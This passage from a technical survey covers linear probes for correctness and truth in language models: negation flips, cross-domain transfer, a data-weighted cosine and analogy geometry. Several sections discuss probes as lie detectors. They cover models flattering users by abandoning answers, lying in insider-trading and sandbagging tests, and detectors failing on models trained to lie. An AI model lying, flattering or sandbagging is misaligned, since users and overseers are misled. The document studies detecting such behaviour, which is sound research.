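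Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that different kinds of correctness have separate directions, but the biology result doesn't fit that explanation well. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction improved accuracy on biology by 20 points, while the direction computed from biology questions brought no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small and ambiguous set of biology examples. If so, the low cosine may reflect a poor estimate of the biology direction, and the model could use much the same direction for both subjects.

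Noise can considerably lower the cosine between two probes. Suppose two estimates of the same direction each have a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction, and their errors are unrelated. Their cosine with each other is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. To interpret a low cosine between probes for two tasks, we would need to know the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of one task's data.

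### Joint training on supplied answers

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, also supplied the answers. In eight models, they compressed each activation to five numbers, choosing the dimensions that varied most with the labels, and then trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA. They tested the probe on SciQ (science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and FEVER (claims to check). The average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

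On a fourth set, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes ranked answers in the wrong order more often than not, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98. Cho and colleagues measured an absolute cosine of only 0.08 between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval probe directions. If noise were equal in every direction, a cosine of -0.08 would give an AUROC of about 0.43, so the lowest scores need some further explanation.

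HaluEval may also not measure knowledge. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached 0.98 on HaluEval when trained on it, but only 0.58 on SciQ. Right and wrong answers in HaluEval probably differ in some superficial way that even GPT-2 represents, and this difference may cause the reversal.

Cho and colleagues then trained probes on several datasets together. The table gives averages over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. Its last column averages their results for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Those probes used eight dimensions instead of five.

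| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Joint training | Trained on the test set's own kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

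For the three largest models, the gains on SciQ and CommonsenseQA were between 23 and 42 points. Mistral gained the most, but it started below chance, and reversing the sign of its probe alone would have raised its average from 0.39 to 0.61. The GPT-2 models gained little, which could be because they are smaller than the others or because they are the only ones without instruction tuning.

It matters a lot whether the joint training included the test dataset. Cho and colleagues describe the joint training as leave-one-out training on three datasets. Since they compare four datasets, the probe tested on SciQ most likely learned only from TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, but they don't list the training sets for each test. If the test dataset was left out, the joint probe on Qwen2 7B came within about three points of a dedicated probe on a dataset it hadn't seen, which none of Azizian and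 colleagues' mixtures achieved.

### Why the two mixture results can both hold

On that reading, both studies left out the target and got different results, but they tested their probes on different tasks. Azizian and colleagues' probes had to detect mistakes among the model's own answers. Cho and colleagues' probes had to distinguish right from wrong answers written by someone else, many of which the model would never have given. That task is closer to judging whether a statement is true.

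A model's own right answers come mostly from questions that are easy for it, so a probe trained on the model's answers can score well by learning what makes a question easy in that dataset. In trivia this might be a famous name, which doesn't help in mathematics. Supplying both a right and a wrong answer to each question also removes this shortcut, because recognising easy questions no longer helps the probe tell right answers from wrong ones.

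For Qwen2 7B on CommonsenseQA, Cho and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.96 on supplied answers but 0.69 on the model's own answers, even though the detector was trained on the same dataset. They didn't test joint training on the models' own answers.

The two studies also covered different ranges of subjects. Cho and colleagues' four sets contain no mathematics, and they resemble the general-knowledge sets between which probes transferred in Azizian and colleagues' study. Compression may also have helped transfer. For Qwen2 7B, a TruthfulQA probe on all 3,584 dimensions scored 0.50 on SciQ and 0.47 on CommonsenseQA, and reducing the activations to five dimensions raised both scores by 0.14. Azizian and colleagues used the full activations, so their linear probes may have learned more of the peculiarities of each set.

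For the questions in Cho and colleagues' transfer test, an easier method is to ask the model whether an answer is correct and use the probability it gives to "Yes" as the score. With Qwen2 7B, this gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, slightly better than the jointly trained probe's average. On TruthfulQA, it gave only 0.48, compared with 0.93 for a detector based on the model's activations. A transferable probe would be most useful for confident misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA, but the joint-training averages don't include that dataset as a test set.

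## Probes for true statements and lies

A correctness probe separates a model's own right answers from its wrong ones, whereas a truth probe classifies statements the model has read, such as "The city of Paris is in France", as true or false. Researchers usually write these statements themselves. They hope that a direction learned from the statements will also detect lies, since a model that lies presumably still represents its statement as false.

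### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. To find where a model represents truth, they used a prompt that ends with a request to judge whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. They then swapped in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one layer and one token at a time. The model's answer moved toward "TRUE" when they swapped activations at the city's name, at the last word and full stop of the statement, or at the very end of the prompt. They took the activations for their probes from the end of the statement.

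The researchers' preferred probe is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy.

True statements are often more probable as text than false ones, so these probes might have learned probability instead of truth. Negated statements help distinguish the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets of such negated statements.

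Marks and Tegmark also added their directions to the activations for false translations. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. Logistic regression on the same data gave a direction that scored only 0.33, although both directions classified translations about equally well. But a direction computed from probable and improbable text scored 0.70. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 for these translations, so this test doesn't separate them very well.

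The truth directions for different datasets didn't always match. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements with "larger than" and "smaller than" had opposite truth directions, while in the largest model they shared one. Also in the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then similar in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain other features that correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. For example, Beijing and China are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

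### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that a truth detector can do worse than guessing on negated statements. They rebuilt an earlier detector, a small nonlinear network, using activations from a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. They trained it on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, and it classified scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer. Its accuracy was only 37% to 41% on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

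Adding the plain versions of the facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann call this surprisingly poor. But the negations made up only about 3% of the training statements, so a probe could get nearly all of them wrong and still fit the training data well.

They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels on pairs of a statement and its negation. It requires only that the two probabilities add up to about 1 and aren't both near one half. A probe can meet this requirement by detecting the word "not" instead of truth. At the last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and its accuracy was 55%.

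Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem goes beyond negation. A probe could learn "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" instead of "true" and score just as well on any statements that researchers can label with confidence. Better datasets can rule out some of these alternatives, but researchers can label statements where the truth differs from common belief only if they know the truth themselves.

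### How a truth direction flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negations with two directions. The general truth direction $t_G$ separates true from false statements of both kinds. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ separates them too, but with the opposite sign for negated sentences. Leaving aside everything else in the activation, this gives

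$$h = \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and -1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for a plain sentence and -1 for a negated one.

In statements about cities, the product $\tau p$ is 1 when the city is in the named country and -1 when it isn't, even if the statement contains "not". So $t_P$ could be the kind of association that Marks and Tegmark had in mind.

Suppose $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles and have lengths 2 and 3 respectively. A probe trained on the two plain sentences in the table points from the false one to the true one, in the direction (2, 3). Its score for a sentence is twice the first coordinate plus three times the second.

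| Sentence | True? | Coordinate along $t_G$ | Coordinate along $t_P$ | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | -2 | -3 | -13 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | 2 | -3 | -5 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | -2 | 3 | 5 |

The probe classifies both plain sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, even though the coordinate along $t_G$ separates all four correctly. The plain sentences alone can't identify that coordinate, because both coordinates have the same sign in each of them. A probe using only $t_G$, only $t_P$ or any positive mixture of the two would fit. The negated sentences resolve this ambiguity. Their truth direction is (2, -3), and adding it to (2, 3) cancels the polarity-sensitive part.

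Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this flip in Qwen2.5-1.5B using facts written in all four forms. A direction from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, computed from both kinds, scored 0.954 on negated statements about new facts. The truth directions for plain and negated statements had a cosine of -0.415, close to the -0.38 in the example. In general, if $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular and have lengths $g$ and $p$, the cosine is

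$$\frac{g^2 - p^2}{g^2 + p^2}$$

so the probe reverses whenever $t_P$ is the longer of the two.

Vicidomini then mixed plain and negated pairs and, without using the polarity labels, looked for the direction along which true and false statements differ most. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$. The same happens in the example, where the differences are larger along $t_P$. A method that selects the largest difference finds the wrong direction here, even though the general direction exists and the data contain both kinds of sentence.

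*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the lie detector that Bürger and colleagues built from the two directions. The method subtracts the average activation, then fits a truth direction to the labels by least squares. It also fits a second direction that separates plain from negated sentences, and a final classifier combines an activation's positions along the two. Because the training data includes both kinds of sentence, the least-squares fit gains little from $t_P$, which would help on one kind and hurt on the other.

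The training statements were simple, but the detector also caught lies that Llama 3 8B told in 52 role-played situations. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, the detector was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. A commenter on the summary asked whether $t_G$ might be a mixture of features, one of which could flip on French text, for example. Bürger replied that nobody can rule this out without testing every possible change in the data.

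### The flip depends on the layer

Whether a truth probe carries over from plain statements to negated ones can depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false negations above true ones. The probes in the middle layers worked well on negations.

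At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$. If these shares are used as estimates of $p^2$ and $g^2$, the formula gives a cosine of about -0.6 at layer 7, 0 at layer 12, and a positive value at later layers. Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in Llama 2. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the model's processing and isn't a universal property of how models represent truth.

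This makes it risky to choose a layer by accuracy on the training distribution. The layer 4 probe is very accurate on plain statements but mislabels almost all negations. Vicidomini used results on plain statements to choose a layer about halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the probe at that layer flipped on negations. Choosing a deeper layer may not fix the problem, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negations in the last nine of 60 layers. Their model was older and their probes were nonlinear, and either could explain the difference.

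The best layer also varies with the model and the type of statement. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on plain and negated statements and tested them on sentences with "and" or "or" and on facts from other subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on these test sentences peaked at layer 16, two layers later than on the simple templates. In Gemma 2 9B, Bürger and colleagues' method worked steadily from layer 21 onward, while logistic regression fluctuated.

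### Harder statements and added instructions

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder while keeping the subject the same. One set required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Another used arithmetic with one, two or three operations. The table shows results at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training statements | Test statements | AUROC |
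|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, one operation | Cities: plain, negated and joined by "and" | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic, two operations | Arithmetic, three operations | below 0.65 |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting among five cities | New statements of the same kind | 0.82 |

A probe trained on statements about sums worked well on statements about cities, even though the correctness probes in the previous section mostly failed to transfer between mathematics and general knowledge. But the probe became much less accurate when the arithmetic had a second operation, so the number of steps affected its accuracy more than the subject did.

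A probe trained on counting among two cities transferred badly to counting among five, and its performance dropped as soon as the list had three. This is probably because the model can check two cities one by one without keeping a count. A probe trained directly on five cities still reached 0.82, so the activations contained much of the information, but the transferred probe didn't detect it.

The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could tell if the harder statements were true. If a model can't work out a sum with three operations in one pass, there may be no truth value for a probe to find. The harder statements are also longer, and the largest of the four models had only 9 billion parameters.

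Adding instructions also changed the truth directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For plain, negated and joined facts, the new directions were almost at right angles to those from bare statements. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the new prompts. Directions from differently worded instructions were very similar, and they often transferred better than those from bare statements. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations scored 0.96 on facts with an instruction, but was weak without one.

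The cue to answer may matter more than the question. When Poulis and colleagues kept "Is the following correct?" but left out "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those from bare statements. Replacing the question with nonsense and keeping "Answer:" did move the directions, though not as far. Braun and colleagues suspected a similar effect in steering vectors, whose direction depended on whether the model was about to answer or had already answered.

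### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer across a much wider range of statements, mainly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They used five kinds of truth:

- Definitional: a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- Logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
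- Fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- Ethical: telling the jury the correct information is not wrong.

In every set except the ethical one, they presented each claim as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact." They made the false claims by inserting "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong name, so that no single change of wording revealed which claims were false.

Probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also detected some of the lies in earlier honesty tests, which cover insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-played lying.

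To collect flattering lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions to find out which answer it preferred. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user, which happened 8.5% of the time. In the matching honest example, the same user favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both examples, so agreement alone can't distinguish the lie from the honest answer.

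The probes for the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these lies, which is close to guessing. The results were about the same when the researchers kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so gaps in the model's knowledge don't seem to explain the low scores. The multiple-choice format may contribute, because the model's reply names a lettered option instead of stating a fact, and function vectors also transferred poorly to multiple choice.

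In the other difficult set, the user asks for falsehoods. The prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or a false statement. Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies because they violate the user's request. This use of the word is debatable, but it makes the set a useful test. A probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracked honesty toward the user should score near 1. The probes for ordinary truth again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither.

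In the opposite direction, a probe trained on this set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. The probe had apparently learned something related to literal truth, but in reverse, with "true" on the side labelled as lying.

### A general direction that single domains don't reveal

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, including both difficult sets. It did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that the earlier probes had failed to find them. They propose that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one, and that a probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of them.

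This kind of existence doesn't require much, as the sum of separate correctness probes in the previous section showed. Let $\delta_j$ now be the difference between the average activations for honest and dishonest statements in domain $j$. A direction $w$ separates the averages the right way round in every domain if

$$w \cdot \delta_j > 0 \quad \text{for every } j$$

Ten domains give ten conditions on $w$, which has 8,192 entries. A suitable $w$ always exists unless some of the differences cancel each other out, but how accurately it separates individual statements depends on the noise.

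Ying and colleagues are right that poor transfer between two domains doesn't rule out a general direction. In the example with "not", the direction $t_G$ worked for all four sentences, but training a probe on plain sentences did not favor $t_G$ over $t_P$. The same could be true of flattering lies. Many directions work equally well on factual statements, and the training method picks one of them for reasons unrelated to flattery. Only examples from the target domain, or from one that resembles it in the relevant way, can rule out the directions that fail there.

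For the same reason, the joint probe's success on ten domains doesn't guarantee that it will work on an eleventh. None of its ten conditions constrains $w \cdot \delta_{11}$, which could be positive, negative or zero. More varied training can still help in practice if new domains share directions with old ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found better transfer to new tasks after training on more than 40 datasets. But correctness probes trained on six question sets did badly on the seventh. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that lie detectors that read activations lost much of their accuracy on models trained to lie. Ying and colleagues recommend making training data as diverse as possible, but warn that this can never guarantee coverage.

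### Erasing directions one at a time

If probes for definitions work almost perfectly on empirical facts, both may use the same direction. Ying and colleagues tested this with a method called LEACE, which erases from the activations whatever a linear probe could use to tell true from false in one chosen domain. They then trained new probes on what was left.

Probes for the erased domain fell to chance, as expected, but probes trained on the other domains separated their own true and false statements as well as before. If the truth directions of two domains were exactly parallel, erasing one would have erased the other. The domains must therefore have additional directions of their own, despite the near-perfect transfer between them.

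After the researchers erased a domain, a new probe might still transfer to some of the remaining domains but fail on others, depending on which domain they had erased. This suggests that some directions are shared by several domains but not all. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping directions to these results, and it assigned the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. The fit assumes that the contributions of different directions to AUROC add up, so the exact numbers of domains are uncertain.

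A different procedure isolates the two ends of the range. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction $v$ (scaled to length 1) from every activation,

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\, v$$

and trained another probe on the remainder. Repeating this gave five mutually perpendicular directions that all worked across domains. The first was between 85% accurate, on logical claims, and 100% accurate, on insider trading. There is thus no unique general direction.

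They then removed directions that only some domains share and trained separate probes for each domain. Most were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the others. This shows that strictly domain-specific directions exist, though the procedure favours finding them because it has already removed most of what the domains share.

### A cosine that takes the data into account

Ying and colleagues could explain the pattern of transfer almost completely by comparing the probes' directions, but not with the ordinary cosine. Across all pairs of domains, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in transfer ($R^2 = 0.56$), while the data-weighted version mentioned in the first section explained 98%. This Mahalanobis cosine between the weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$ of two probes is

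$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test domain's activations. If the data vary equally in every direction, $\Sigma$ drops out and the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

On the test data, $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$ is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the terms under the square roots are the variances of those scores. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the scores. It measures how closely the probes agree on actual activations and ignores differences between the probes in directions in which the activations don't vary.

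Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.1 along the other. Two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, -3). Their ordinary cosine is

$$\frac{1 - 9}{10} = -0.8$$

so they look nearly opposite. With the variances 9 and 0.01 as weights, the result is

$$\frac{9 - 9 \times 0.01}{9 + 9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.98$$

The large weights on the second axis hardly affect the scores, because the activations barely vary along it. Real activations also vary little in most dimensions. In Ying and colleagues' data, most of the variation lies in fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192, and a probe's weights in the rest are mostly noise.

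This also helps explain the close fit. The test domain's own probe is nearly perfect, so its scores are a good substitute for the correct labels, and another probe's correlation with those scores indicates how well that probe will do. If scores are normally distributed within each class and the classes are equally large, AUROC rises almost linearly with a probe's correlation with the labels. Correlations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 correspond to AUROCs of 0.61, 0.73, 0.86 and 0.97. In simulations with five types of data, the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 95% of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%.

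The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains here, even pairs with almost perfect transfer. This is another reason to doubt Azizian and colleagues' claim that correctness directions are nearly perpendicular, but not a reason to doubt the poor transfer they observed.

### Which directions change the output

A direction that separates true statements from false ones in every domain might still have no effect on what the model says. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured how steering changed the log ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

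Directions specific to one domain raised the log ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average (about 5% in the ratio itself), and the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about 7%). The specific directions mostly made wrong answers less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so. Effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer, so steering reinforced what the model already knew and rarely corrected a mistake.

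Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not used by the model itself. But the test favoured the specific directions, because all of its questions were factual, as were most of the domains that supplied those directions. The direction specific to flattering lies did even more harm than the general one, as we would expect if a direction's effect depends on how well it matches the test.

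Marks and Tegmark's results also show that a truth direction can steer a model outside the domain it came from, since a direction learned from statements about cities changed the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish words. They measured whether the model called a given statement true, while Ying and colleagues measured which answer a model would give to a question. A direction could influence verdicts on statements much more than answers to questions.

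### Flattering lies before and after post-training

Post-training, which turns a model trained only to predict text into a chat assistant, appears to make flattering lies harder to detect with ordinary truth probes. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models from before and after post-training. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected flattering lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter base models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the corresponding chat models. The directions of probes trained on ordinary truths and probes trained on flattering lies also became less similar.

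The researchers suggest this could help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. If a model represents a flattering answer as very different from a falsehood, whatever discourages it from stating falsehoods may not discourage it from flattering. The comparison can't establish this, because post-training changes many things at once, including how a model represents a conversation with a user. In two pairs of Qwen models, the drop appeared only when the researchers used a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

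A truth direction tested on a base model may detect fewer lies in the chat model made from it, even if it still works on plain facts. Because 0.74 is already a weak score, Ying and colleagues conclude that reliable detection of flattering lies requires examples of them in the training data, in both base and chat models.

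## Why some directions are shared and others are not

A plural offset computed from one set of nouns works to some extent for other nouns, while a truth direction learned from plain sentences can reverse on negated ones. One explanation for both results is that when two concepts affect text independently, a model can give each a single direction that works everywhere. When they interact, the direction for one depends on the value of the other.

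### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe a word as a list of attributes with two values each, such as male or female, royal or common, and singular or plural. They assume that each attribute multiplies the chance of two words appearing near each other by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes. For example, if the factor for gender is 1.5 when two words match and 0.5 when they differ, and the factor for rank is 1.8 when they match and 0.2 when they differ, then "king" and "queen" appear together 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 times as often as chance would predict, and "king" and "man" 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 times as often.

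Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. Let $\alpha_{ik}$ be the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$, either 1 or -1. If the two values of every attribute are equally common, then

$$\log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} = \delta + \sum_k \gamma_k\, \alpha_{ik}\, \alpha_{jk}$$

where $\delta$ is a constant and $\gamma_k$ is the strength of attribute $k$. Programs such as GloVe learn vectors whose dot products approximate the left-hand side. Apart from the constant, the vectors

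$$w_i = \big(\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,\alpha_{i1},\; \sqrt{\gamma_2}\,\alpha_{i2},\; \dots\big)$$

have exactly the right dot products. Changing a word from male to female changes one entry by $2\sqrt{\gamma}$ and leaves the others alone, so the offset from "man" to "woman" equals the offset from "king" to "queen". If one value of an attribute is more common than the other, the formula gains extra terms, but each attribute still makes the same contribution to every word's vector, and the offsets stay equal.

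On this account, a relation has a common offset if its word pairs all differ in the same attribute and agree on everything else. Verbs and their past tenses nearly meet this condition. Synonym pairs have no such attribute, and a company differs from its chief executive in many ways that vary from one company to the next.

Real offsets are far from equal, though. In word2vec, even offsets for grammatical endings had an average cosine of only about 0.3. The model from Korchinski and colleagues explains why offsets are similar at all, but not why the similarity is so weak. The researchers acknowledge that it leaves out hierarchical attributes and words with several meanings, such as "bank".

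### When two attributes interact

Now let the effect of gender depend on rank. Write $a = 1$ for royal words and $-1$ for common ones, and $b = 1$ for female words and $-1$ for male ones. Let $r$, $f$ and $i$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let a word's vector be

$$w = a\,r + b\,f + c\,(ab)\,i$$

The last term is the interaction, which depends on the combination of rank and gender, and $c$ sets its size. Going from male to female changes $b$ from $-1$ to $1$, so the gender offset is $2(f + c\,i)$ for royal words and $2(f - c\,i)$ for common ones. The cosine between the two is

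$$\frac{1 - c^2}{1 + c^2}$$

This is 1 for $c = 0$, 0.6 for $c = 0.5$ and 0 for $c = 1$. For larger $c$ it is negative, so a gender direction learned from common words assigns royal words the wrong gender. Truth directions reverse on negated sentences in the same way, because truth interacts with "not".

Averaging the two offsets cancels $i$ and leaves $f$, which is why training on examples from both contexts helps so much. Even when $c = 1$, the average has a cosine of 0.71 with each offset. But averaging over royal and common words removes only the interaction with rank. If gender also interacts with language, the average offset from English words may still fail on French ones.

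The attribute model also shows how an interaction can arise between attributes that affect text independently. With the factors from the earlier example, the co-occurrence ratio of two words with ranks $a$ and $a'$ and genders $b$ and $b'$ is

$$(1 + 0.8\,aa')(1 + 0.5\,bb') = 1 + 0.8\,aa' + 0.5\,bb' + 0.4\,(ab)(a'b')$$

Vectors that reproduce these ratios without logarithms need an extra entry for the product $ab$. Its square is 0.8 times that of the gender entry, so $c^2 = 0.8$ and the two gender offsets have a cosine of 0.11. If the vectors reproduce the logarithms of the ratios instead, the product term disappears and the cosine is 1. Whether a direction is shared can therefore depend on both the statistics and how a model encodes them.

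A low cosine between function vectors from different prompt formats doesn't always mean that format and relation interact. If the multiple-choice format adds the same large vector to every relation, Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors will have a low cosine across formats even if the offset from "antonym" to "synonym" is identical in each.

### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues built vectors from the co-occurrence counts of 10,000 words in Wikipedia and tested them on the Google analogy questions. Vectors based on logarithms were more accurate than those based on raw ratios, as the model predicts. The raw ratios still supported some analogies, because an interaction is weaker than either attribute that produces it (0.4 compared with 0.8 and 0.5 in the example). Vectors with few dimensions keep only the strongest patterns, so they drop most interactions. But attributes vary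 widely in strength, so the interaction of two strong attributes can be stronger than a third, weak attribute.

The model also explains why analogies still work when the data are noisy or incomplete. Gender affects entries throughout the table of co-occurrences, so its total weight grows in proportion to the number of words. Random errors partly cancel, so their weight grows only with the square root of that number. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added noise to the remaining entries. Analogies still worked very well as long as the vectors had at least 12 dimensions.

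Analogies still work when the two words in a pair never appear together in the data. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos showed this for the gender analogy in 2020 by deleting all sentences that contain both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". Korchinski and colleagues set the co-occurrences of such pairs to zero in the Wikipedia table, one category of analogies at a time, and accuracy barely fell. With eight attributes, the table has 256 words and 65,536 entries, and only 256 entries (0.4%) belong to pairs that differ in gender alone. The vector for "king" still reflects how often the word appears near every other male and female word.

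Factual relations may depend more on direct evidence in the training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* counts how often the subjects and objects of 25 factual relations appear together in that text. This frequency correlated at 0.82 with how reliably a relation map could edit the model's answers. Even early in training, edits to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model worked more than 90% of the time for relations whose subject-object pairs appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a smaller OLMo model.

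These correlations don't show that the pairs themselves are necessary, since facts that appear often in text also tend to have a lot of related text around them. But the frequencies of subjects alone (0.66) and objects alone (0.59) were weaker predictors.

### Months and years

When a concept has more than two values, the offsets between them may not be parallel even without an interaction. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. They proved that vectors learned from such statistics vary like sine and cosine waves over the year. The slowest pair of waves places the months on a circle, and faster, weaker waves add ripples to it.

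On the circle, each month is 30 degrees past the one before. The offset from January to February is at right angles to the offset from April to May and opposite to the offset from July to August. So no single offset works for "next month", and the twelve offsets average to zero. Here too, a relation map can succeed where an offset fails, because a single matrix that rotates the circle by 30 degrees works for every month.

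Years don't repeat, so the same theory places them on an open curve instead of a circle. A linear probe can recover the year from a word's vector, and it gets more precise as the vectors include more of the faster waves. But the offset from one decade to the next changes direction along the curve. A linear probe can therefore recover a concept easily even when no single direction changes that concept by a fixed amount.

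The predicted shapes appear in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. They remain when all sentences that mention two months together are removed from the text, at least in vectors with a moderate number of dimensions. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, whose frequency depends on the time of year. Each month's vector reflects its links to all of these words.

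### How training makes directions parallel

These theories start from the statistics of text and say little about how a network's directions change during training. Yang and colleagues solve this problem exactly for a simple network that learns about red and blue squares and circles. They measure how parallel the shape directions for the two colours are, and compare the strength of the interaction between shape and colour with the strength of shape itself. If $\nu$ is the ratio of the two, the cosine is

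$$\frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu}$$

which is the formula from the gender example with $\nu = c^2$. The inputs have a ratio $\nu_x$, and the targets (the outputs that the network should learn to produce) have a ratio $\nu_y$. After long training, the cosine inside the network approaches

$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

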